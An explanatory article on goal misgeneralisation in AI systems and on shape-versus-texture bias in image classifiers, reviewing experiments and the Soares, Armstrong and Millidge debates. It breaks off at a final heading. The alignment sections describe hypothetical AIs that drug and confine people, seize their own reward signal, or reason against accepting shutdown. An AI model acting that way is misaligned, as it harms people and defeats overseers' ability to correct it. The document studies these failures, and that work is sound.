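# How neural networks generalise concepts and goals beyond their training data

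## What it means for a network to generalise a concept or a goal

In machine learning, generalisation is how a trained system behaves on inputs it was not trained on. A network that sorts photographs of animals has to sort new photographs, and software that learned to drive in one city may have to drive in another. Engineers usually test this with new examples of the same kind as the training data. Inputs of a different kind are harder, because the training examples leave open what the network should do with them, and two networks that handle every training example correctly can respond to the new inputs quite differently.

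Researchers who study how a network generalises a concept ask how far a learned category or rule extends, for example whether the network's "wolf" category includes the animals that a person would call wolves. For goals, they ask which outcome a trained system brings about once its surroundings change. Both questions matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and much of the debate in that field depends on how closely the two are connected.

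### Training and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the network's outputs score better on a chosen measure.

A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list. It learns from inputs that people have labelled. A reinforcement-learning agent observes its environment, such as a game or a simulated room, and chooses an action. It then receives a number called the reward, which the designer has set up to be high when things go as intended. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy so that it collects more reward. A language model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next in a text. Developers then usually fine-tune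 the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for the kind of answer the developers want.

A network's training distribution is the range of inputs or situations it trains on and how often each occurs. Inputs that differ from it in kind or frequency are out-of-distribution. For example, a night-time photograph is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on daylight photographs.

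A well-known example shows why the data alone cannot settle which rule a network learns. Stuart Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, recalls a classifier for telling wolves from huskies. All the wolf pictures had snow in them, and the classifier went on to label any picture with a light background as a wolf. Stripped down to two features, the case looks like this:

| | Animal's build | Ground | Correct label | Rule A: go by build | Rule B: go by ground |
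|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the training pictures | wolf | snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| The other half | husky | grass | husky | husky | husky |
| A new picture | husky | snow | husky | husky | **wolf** |

Both rules make zero errors in training, and they would still make none on a million more pictures of the same two sorts, but they give opposite answers on the husky in the snow. Two other rules also fit the training data: "wolf only if the build and the ground both point to a wolf", and "wolf if either does". Two yes-or-no features give four possible inputs. Training fixes the answer for two of them, and each of the other two can go either way, so four rules fit. A real photograph has thousands of features, so the rules that fit are far too many to list.

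Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the same point in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the functions that a network computes under two different settings of its parameters. Misgeneralisation is possible whenever both functions score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which function training produces depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well. If a network learns to detect a broad patch of white more easily than the shape of a muzzle, training is more likely to produce the snow rule.

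Someone could add huskies in snow to the training set, although this approach only works for gaps that somebody has thought of. Armstrong accepts that a well-trained image model with enough pictures would probably identify the wolves correctly, but objects that adding pictures only enlarges the training data until the test is no longer out-of-distribution.

### Failing with and without competence

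A classifier that labels the husky a wolf has misapplied a concept to an unfamiliar input. An agent acts over many steps and can fail in ways that require a further distinction, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with a single agent.

Their agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional space full of obstacles and has to visit a set of coloured spheres in an order chosen at random for each episode. It receives positive reward for a correct visit and negative reward for a wrong one, and it observes its past reward. During training, an expert bot also visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learns to follow the bot, and typically gets the order right on its first try.

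When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a capability failure, because the agent's skill did not carry over to the changed view. The researchers then restored the view and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent got past the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the anti-expert to the wrong spheres and accumulated negative reward. An agent with the intended goal would have followed for a sphere or two, registered the penalty and started to explore on its own. The behaviour fitted a proxy goal, "follow the partner", which had produced much the same paths as the intended goal during training. Competent pursuit of a proxy goal in a new environment is called goal misgeneralisation.

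In this environment, capably pursuing the wrong goal also led to lower reward than acting incompetently. An agent that stands still or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues argue more generally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

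Both papers try to make the idea exact. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions it produces. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function *R*, the other as a mere "device" *d*, a policy that optimises nothing. Each explanation assigns the trajectory a probability, averaged over all the candidates with prior weights η:

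*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over reward functions

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over devices

A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and the first probability is, on average, greater than the second. The same quantities can be used to estimate the agent's goal, since the probability of a goal *R* given the trajectory τ is proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*).

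Shah and colleagues give a three-part definition of goal misgeneralisation, meant to also cover systems trained without reinforcement learning. First, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it there much faster than learning from scratch. Second, it must fail to do that task well, and third, it must do some other task well instead. The first condition is an addition to the definition by Langosco and colleagues, and it excludes systems that could not have achieved the intended goal anyway. The definition describes behaviour and does not require the system to represent a goal or want anything.

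Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Nearly every realistic task meets both, so whether the failure occurs depends mostly on inductive bias. They expect this bias to favour proxies fairly often, because a proxy may rest on simpler features ("go right" rather than "get the coin", in the platform game CoinRun) or may bring reward more often. They illustrate this with human evolution. People mostly care about food and love, which are simpler to pursue than a maximal number of descendants.

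Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, which is caused by a badly specified reward. Suppose the designer of the sphere environment had mistakenly rewarded the agent for touching spheres in any order. An agent that shuttled between the two nearest spheres would then score very well without doing what the designer wanted. The agent that followed the anti-expert had instead learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, so it scored badly. Researchers can therefore use the score to distinguish the two problems, provided the reward still makes sense in the new environment. That is easy to arrange in a simulation but much harder elsewhere.

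### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A system can represent a concept accurately and still not pursue it, so a better grasp of concepts may not correct bad goals. A system that understood exactly what its designers meant by "the right order" or "happiness" would have no reason to mistake something else for it, but could still pursue a different goal.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this argument in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). Soares points out that GPT-4 could already explain why keeping isolated people on opioids should not count as making them happy. Any AI powerful enough to transform the world would presumably understand that too. Training has to make this concept, and no other, govern what the system does. Soares thinks it quite possible to reward a system for making people happy,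 separately teach it what people mean by happiness, and still end up with a system whose target differs wildly from its own explicit understanding. On a smaller scale, the sphere agent kept following the anti-expert even though its observations included the penalties.

The argument challenges a current view, expressed in *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, that people can now convey to a computer what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which was impossible ten years ago. This is hard to dispute as a claim about what computers understand, but whether that understanding governs their behaviour is a separate question. Armstrong, who disagrees with Soares about much else, agrees with him that an AI may know which course people would consider best and still not follow it.

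### One problem or two

Soares's essay opens by dividing what other writers call goal misgeneralisation into two failures. Imagine an AI that, in training, tells people jokes, buys them flowers and listens to their troubles. In the first version, it cares about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness includes an odd edge case. Once it is powerful, it locks every human in a separate, well-defended cell and supplies them with opiates. In the second version, it never cared about happiness. Its friendly behaviour came from a balance among other drives, perhaps for energy and memory. With more power, that balance shifts, and it spends most of its resources on things that have little to do with anyone's happiness.

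Soares thinks the two AIs need different remedies. The AI with the odd concept needs one that matches its designers' even in extreme cases, while the AI with the bundle of drives first needs to acquire a single concept to care about. Soares finds "misgeneralisation" a poor word for both problems, especially for the second. Primates that became clever enough to invent condoms had no concept of genetic fitness guiding their behaviour, so they did not misgeneralise one.

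Readers of the essay disputed the division. A co-author of the paper by Langosco and colleagues replied that only the bundle of drives is goal misgeneralisation. On this view, if the system is rewarded for happy humans and the drugged prisoners count as happy, it is doing well by its training objective and the fault is in the specification. The co-author also conceded that the paper's formal definition has many flaws, including that it extends a reward function beyond the training distribution. Another reader thought that one clean wrong goal and many fragmentary desires differ only in degree. A third defended the word "misgeneralisation", arguing that "generalisation" need only mean whatever the system does in new situations, and "mis-" that the programmer did not intend it.

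Armstrong also rejects the older division between misgeneralised and misspecified goals. In his view they are variations of one problem, because in both the designer never fully conveys the intended goal to the machine. The first part of his two-part 2026 essay, *Value generalisation theory of change*, argues that goals such as "save lives" or "increase human happiness" refer to features of a model of the world, and that no one can define those features for every possible future. When the model changes, because the environment has changed or the system has discovered new options, the old goal no longer has a settled meaning and has to be extended. Armstrong calls such a change "model splintering". Failures usually attributed to bad specification then look like failures to extend the goal correctly. A proxy measure may have been adequate in its original setting but break when a powerful optimiser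 makes it a target. An AI that seizes control of its own reward signal has treated the signal as the goal rather than as information about the goal. Armstrong allows one possible exception, inner alignment, which *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that their good behaviour carries over to situations nobody can check.

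Soares would ask whether the sphere agent had a warped concept of the right order ("the order my partner takes") or no concept of order, only a habit of following. Its behaviour fits either description, and training episodes with unreliable partners might well fix either problem. The distinction matters little in such a simple system, but it would matter more in one that can say what the right order is and then ignores it.

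Armstrong's account fits the agent. The designers knew that the partner was only a source of hints, and nothing in the training conveyed this. But the account leaves out which repair an engineer needs to make. The reward was already correct, even with the anti-expert present, so rewriting it would not have helped. Only different episodes could have separated the two goals. When a careless designer rewards every sphere touched, the reward formula has to change, because more episodes under the old formula would only reinforce the shuttling. Armstrong argues persuasively that the two faults have a common origin, but they need different repairs, which is reason enough to keep the two names.

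### Whether competence or good goals carry further

If concepts and goals can generalise differently, one may do so more reliably than the other as systems encounter situations less like their training data. There are two opposing expectations about which one will.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects competence to generalise further than alignment. Very different tasks, Soares argues, teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and these lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as the laws of arithmetic lie behind countless facts about sharing out apples. Many kinds of training therefore lead towards the same general competence, which Soares compares to a well that systems slide into. But this leaves open what the competence is used for, and no comparable force draws that purpose towards what people want. Growing competence may even undo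 earlier safety training. Being switched off interferes with almost any objective, and a system that plans well will recognise this, so its reasoning will work against a trained habit of accepting shutdown. Soares's evidence is that humans evolved the ability to reason about genetic fitness but did not start eating or having sex for its sake. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which capabilities leap far beyond the training distribution and alignment fails to follow.

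Armstrong gives a related reason for thinking goals the harder part. A system that improves its picture of the world may refine or drop concepts that stop being useful, as physics did with heat and biology with vitalism. But if it is instructed to avoid human suffering, it must not drop the concept of "suffering", which has to survive each change of theory and stretch to cover new cases. Extending a value also involves moral choices that observation does not settle, even though unlimited observation would eventually correct a false theory. His conclusion is less fatalistic than Soares's. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he says that things go badly wrong if the world model changes and the goals keep their old naive definition, but that if a system's goals change along with its model, part of the alignment problem is solved.

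Beren Millidge (2024) expects the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, mainly because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and most people can tell whether an imagined situation would be good without knowing how to bring it about. Children know what they want long before they can get it. Language models also support this argument. The reward model, which scores answers during fine-tuning, is often just a small layer on top of a large network, and it works well without much training effort. Human writing is full of talk about values, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to understand them with almost no extra effort. Uncertainty is also less of a problem for a judge, which can assume that an outcome is bad when unsure and lose little, while an agent has to be right about the world to get anything done.

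Much of this concerns the ability to recognise good outcomes, and Soares had already agreed that capable systems will have this ability. He and Millidge disagree about whether the part of a system that judges outcomes will control the part that acts. Millidge is more tentative here. He writes that it is trivial to get an agent to plan for a specified value if it plans explicitly with a model of the world, but he does not fully understand how to instil values in systems that partly act without such planning. He also warns that an agent that optimises hard against a weaker reward model may find inputs that the model misjudges.

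Some researchers have since moved closer to Millidge's view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some now believe most of the work on alignment is done. It also reports that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

There is also experimental support, which concerns behaviour rather than understanding. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data to conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computation on only the standard data. The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations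 from outside the new dataset, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for multiple testing, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were significant. In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a scoring system).

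Good conduct, then, can spread well beyond the subject in which a model learned it. Soares's prediction is about a later stage, and he does not count this sort of evidence against it. In the 2022 essay, he predicted that systems would improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. He admits that this makes the prediction hard to test. He could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined the model behind the prediction, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say beforehand what those thresholds would be.

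## Image classifiers when shape and texture disagree

The classifier that took huskies for wolves relied on the snow around the animal, but the animal itself also offers more than one cue. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and the texture of its fur, and because the two nearly always occur together, a network can classify cats correctly by learning either. Until about 2018, a common view was that networks learn shape, with early layers detecting edges, later layers combining the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognising whole objects such as cars. Some results conflicted with this view, because networks could classify pictures whose overall shape had been scrambled but did badly on sketches, which have shape but no texture.

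### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested the two explanations with pictures in which shape and texture belong to different categories. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles, all from 16 everyday categories. They combined these into 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They used only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly.

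The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and build up from local patterns. All four had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Ten people also saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed. Their instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Among the answers that matched one of the two cues, the split was:

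| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A further group of people, whom the researchers told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still gave many shape answers.

To test whether the photographs or the network design caused the difference, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on this "Stylized-ImageNet" gave shape answers 81% of the time. The same architecture can therefore learn either cue, and training on ordinary ImageNet does little to push it towards shape. A modified ResNet-50 that uses only patches nine pixels wide still includes the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only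 10% of the repainted ones.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentages for shape in the table are the networks' shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network sees 1,000 conflict images and names the shape category for 200, the texture category for 600 and something else for the other 200. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 600), or 25%. This score excludes the 200 answers that matched neither cue, so it does not measure how often the network recognised either one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network naming the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one naming them in 80% and 20%.

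The shape bias score can leave out many answers. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the rates of shape and texture answers separately. Its standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%, so about 40% of its answers matched neither. The score can also rise without any real gain in recognising shape. A network with the same architecture, trained to detect how far a picture had been rotated and then fitted with a classifier, had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for the ordinary version. It gave about as many shape answers (14.2% against 13.5%) but far fewer texture answers (29.8% against 48.2%).

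### Removing one feature at a time

In 2025 the title of the original paper acquired a "not". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the test's design:

- The textures were impure. They also carried colour and pieces of shape, such as contours and parts of silhouettes, so a "texture" answer may have come from something else.
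- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. CNNs add up local evidence from the whole picture, so the texture category had more of the image on its side.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Independent evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. When Doshi, Konkle and colleagues removed the texture from around the object, shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks (*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, 2025). The objection about icons is harder to assess. The group told to pick textures clicked on the same icons, so its answers cannot rule out that objection.

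Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature of an ordinary photograph at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The results below are percentages of each observer's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

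| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

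The last two are vision transformers, which can directly relate distant patches of an image to each other; CLIP also learned from captions. Moving small pieces of the image, which disrupts local shape, reduced every network's accuracy the most. The standard ResNet-50 kept four-fifths of its accuracy with reduced texture but little more than a quarter with disrupted local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled the second figure with the same architecture, but recent designs such as EfficientNet can still have the problem.

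The pattern also depended on the kind of image. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, which matters in diagnosing skin or tissue samples. Chest X-rays, which have no colour, were the exception. Reducing texture substantially reduced performance on all five aerial and satellite datasets, probably because fields and residential areas look like textures from above.

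### Why the winning cue may not be the important one

The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network gives a category 2 points for a full-strength texture and 1.5 for a clear shape, and needs at least 1 point to recognise an object. If an image combines one category's full-strength texture with another's clear shape, the network chooses the texture's category. But in an ordinary photograph, where the object is small or poorly lit, suppose the texture is only a quarter as strong. The correct category then gets 0.5 points from texture and 1.5 from shape. The network still recognises the object without its texture but fails without its shape, so its ordinary recognition depends on shape.

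Now style transfer covers the whole picture with a full-strength texture from another category. That category gets 2 points and the shape's category gets 1.5, so the network always chooses the texture's category. Its shape bias is zero, even though it could not classify ordinary images without shape. Conflict images show which cue a network prefers, but researchers have to remove a cue to measure how much the network relies on it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a network trained by distillation, which means learning from another network's outputs, moved strongly towards shape on conflict images, but describes this as a shift in preference rather than a reduced reliance on texture.

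### The dispute in 2026

Kim and colleagues criticised the conflict images because style transfer does not control how much of each cue ends up in a picture. In some images, such as a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the shape is unrecognisable. They had 88 people name the shapes and textures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The scoring is also a problem because it limits a network with 1,000 labels to a few categories. If a network's top three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and "rabbit" is not an option, the test records "cat". With all labels allowed, CNNs classified 4% of the conflict images by shape and 21% by texture.

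Their replacement benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, takes shape cues from categories such as clocks and texture cues from categories such as strawberries, and scores each cue separately. The score is the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the correct label's position in the network's ranking of all labels, so a label ranked second scores 1/2. On this benchmark, ResNet-50 has almost no preference: texture's share is 0.49, against 0.77 on the old images. On the old test, adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes designed to mislead the network, also appeared to increase shape bias greatly. The new scores show no increase in the use of either cue. The benchmark is clearly better at showing whether a network can use a cue at all. But part of the case for it is that its results match its designers' expectations about which training methods ought to favour shape. Testing clean cues from different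 categories also reveals little about which cue a network would favour in a single object.

In July 2026 the suppression method came under similar scrutiny. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argued that a loss of accuracy has two possible causes: the network may rely heavily on the feature, or the alteration may have destroyed more of the information that distinguishes the categories. Shuffling pieces and smoothing surfaces have no common unit of strength. Their solution was to measure the damage without the networks under test. They described every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated

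*J* = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images)

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape, at equal levels of damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy under blur, which again suggests that they relied on texture.

This reversal is less clear-cut than it looks because the researchers changed both the calibration and the alterations. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs did worse with blur than with warping; ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping. Much of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues may therefore come from replacing shuffled pieces with warping, and an edge-preserving filter with a blur that also softens contours. Jiang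 and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks and reference features they used. Researchers have not settled how much CNNs rely on texture in ordinary photographs, and the answer may always depend partly on how an experimenter defines texture.

### Cues that a network represents but does not use

A network that classifies a cat-shaped image as "elephant" because of its texture may still encode the cat shape. Hermann and colleagues tested this by freezing networks trained on ImageNet and training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the shape category from their internal activity. Using AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probe identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. AlexNet's own output matched the shape in only 19.3%. For ResNet-50, the probe reached 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape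 was harder to decode from the layers closest to the output, so the final stages of classification seem to discard some shape information.

*Shape or Texture* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that a CNN learns most of its shape information in the first few passes through the training data. A probe shows only that this information is available to a classifier trained to extract it. Still, these networks are a simple example of the gap Soares describes between having a concept and acting on it, because they encode shape but classify images mostly by texture.

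Vision-language models take both an image and written instructions, so a prompt can change which cue they follow without retraining. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of conflict between cues, including foreground against background, coarse against fine detail, and an object against a word printed over it. Under a neutral prompt, the models differed in which cues they followed. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers that followed the object rather than the printed word ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%. An explicit request could push the models almost completely towards either the object or the word. Requests had much less effect when foreground conflicted with background or coarse detail with fine. In those cases, at most 68% of answers followed the requested cue, on models where adding learned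 inputs to the vision component later raised the share to 87–99%. Probes could only weakly detect several of the cues that resisted prompting. Instructions therefore seem to work only when the cue reaches the language part of the model clearly.

### How training images change the outcome

Shape is not especially hard for CNNs to learn. Hermann and colleagues trained them on large letters made of small copies of a different letter, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The usual treatment of ImageNet pictures pushes CNNs towards texture, because random crops often cut off part of an object's outline but leave plenty of its surface. With larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. This time the proportion of shape answers also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, though accuracy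 on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, laid an artificial texture over small photographs from ten categories and varied the probability *p* that it matched the correct label. At *p* = 0.10, which is chance, the trained networks followed the texture in 6.8% of conflict images. At *p* = 0.75, they followed it in 74.7%. Degrading the pictures did not reduce reliance on texture as long as the texture stayed perfectly reliable. The benefit of training with an unreliable texture did not last when the *p* = 0.10 networks were trained further on new data in which texture predicted the label well. They followed the texture in 82.7% of conflict images after one pass through the new data and in 100% after 48 passes.

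A cue's reliability in training thus predicts the direction of the bias fairly well, but not its size. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits and a perfectly reliable texture, a small CNN identified the digit correctly in only 3.2% of conflict images, compared with 48.0% for a small attention-based network.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained a network on images that became clearer as training went on. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. The researchers collected measurements of this development from birth to age 25 and used them to set the training schedule, with each pass through the data representing one to four months of life. Early images were blurred, nearly grey and missing the weaker components of their spatial pattern,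 and later ones gradually approached full quality. All the tests used normal, sharp images.

On a dataset of 1.5 million photographs, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%, within the human range, but lost some accuracy. Shuffling the same levels of image quality in time gave a lower shape bias. Contrast mattered most. In a version that reached 85% with all three changes, contrast development alone gave 73% and blur alone gave 41%. The researchers propose that strong components of an image carry the overall structure of objects, while weak ones carry mostly texture. This would also explain why Park and colleagues gained nothing from degraded pictures that left the texture informative.

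### Recognising a whole shape

A network can give the "shape" answer by recognising an ear or a stretch of outline, without registering how the parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test whether networks recognise the whole arrangement. They used an image generator to make 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same patches, so a network cannot use local texture to tell them apart. The Configural Shape Score is the percentage of the 72 pairs in which the network classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would give a score of about 1%.

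The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance, while ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%), but the one trained only on category labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, scored 77.8%. Training on stylised pictures greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Lu and colleagues saw something similar with abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures found 14.3% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50 and 36.2% for a network trained on the version of their own schedule that most favoured shape.

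Doshi and colleagues also investigated how DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%, solves the anagrams. In one layer at a time, they let each patch exchange information only with neighbours one or two patches away. In the middle layers, this greatly reduced the network's ability to solve the anagrams. Letting each patch exchange information only with more distant patches made almost no difference. The label-trained transformer with the low score depended much less on these long-range connections.

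## Networks on inputs far from anything in training

A picture of a cat with elephant skin still contains two cues that a classifier learned in training. Other unfamiliar inputs, such as a heavily blurred face or a number far larger than any in the training set, contain much less that a network has learned to recognise. The network still produces an output, and researchers have found two common patterns. Some networks drift towards one fixed answer, while others extend the trend they learned at the edge of the training data.

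### The best answer without looking

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed that the fixed answer is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network gave it for every input. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces, so the best constant depends on which loss the designer chose.

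Suppose that 50% of the training pictures show cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which is −log *q* when the network gave the correct category a probability of *q*. A constant answer then has the average loss

*L* = −0.5 log *q*₁ − 0.3 log *q*₂ − 0.2 log *q*₃, where *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ = 1

When the loss is at its minimum, shifting a little probability from one category to another doesn't change it, which requires 0.5/*q*₁ = 0.3/*q*₂ = 0.2/*q*₃. The best constant prediction is therefore 50%, 30% and 20%, matching the proportions in the data. Its loss is 1.03, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities and 1.55 for putting 90% on cats and 5% on each of the others.

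With squared error, the network predicts a number. If half of the training examples have the label 10, 30% have 20 and 20% have 40, the best constant *c* minimises

0.5(*c* − 10)² + 0.3(*c* − 20)² + 0.2(*c* − 40)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c* = 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 19. This is the mean, although no example has that label. Some networks predict both a value and a standard deviation to express uncertainty. Their best constant prediction is the mean and standard deviation of all the labels, here 19 and about 11.4.

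### How far predictions drift

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Some shifts were artificial, such as noise or blur. Others were natural: sketches and artistic renditions instead of photographs, new subtypes of familiar categories, skin images from patients in another country, and product reviews by different customers.

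To measure all these shifts on one scale, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones. The out-of-distribution score was the classifier's average confidence on the new inputs, which is 0.5 when the two sets look alike and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction. As the score rose, the predictions moved closer to that constant for all three kinds of loss. Networks that predicted a standard deviation gave larger ones on less familiar inputs, so their outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

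The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the scale. A test set of only one familiar kind of training image would also score high, because it is easy to tell from the full training mixture. The evidence from reviews is also weaker than the rest. To increase the shift from the training data, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified, and a network is likely to be less certain about those anyway.

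Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the weakening of unfamiliar signals as they pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming activity by its weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to the few directions of activity that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces activity that lies partly outside those directions, so each multiplication preserves less of it. By the last layers the biases largely determine the output, and in the networks they examined, the biases alone gave nearly the best constant.

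The exceptions fit this explanation. Images altered to mislead a digit classifier produced stronger activity in the network than normal digits did, and its predictions were further from the constant. Another network, which estimated age from faces, gave predictions closer to the constant when the pictures were blurred, but predicted higher ages when black and white pixels were scattered over them. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So an input can be very different from the training data and still contain a strong version of a cue the network uses.

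Later evidence on the weakening signal is mixed. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker internal activity, even with ordinary cross-entropy training. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that natural photographs from outside ImageNet's categories often produce stronger activity than ImageNet's own pictures. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a standard classifier for driving scenes remained overconfident on image features very unlike its training data. The drift is therefore a tendency that depends on the network and the images, and Kang and colleagues could not say exactly when to expect it.

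### Networks that continue in a straight line

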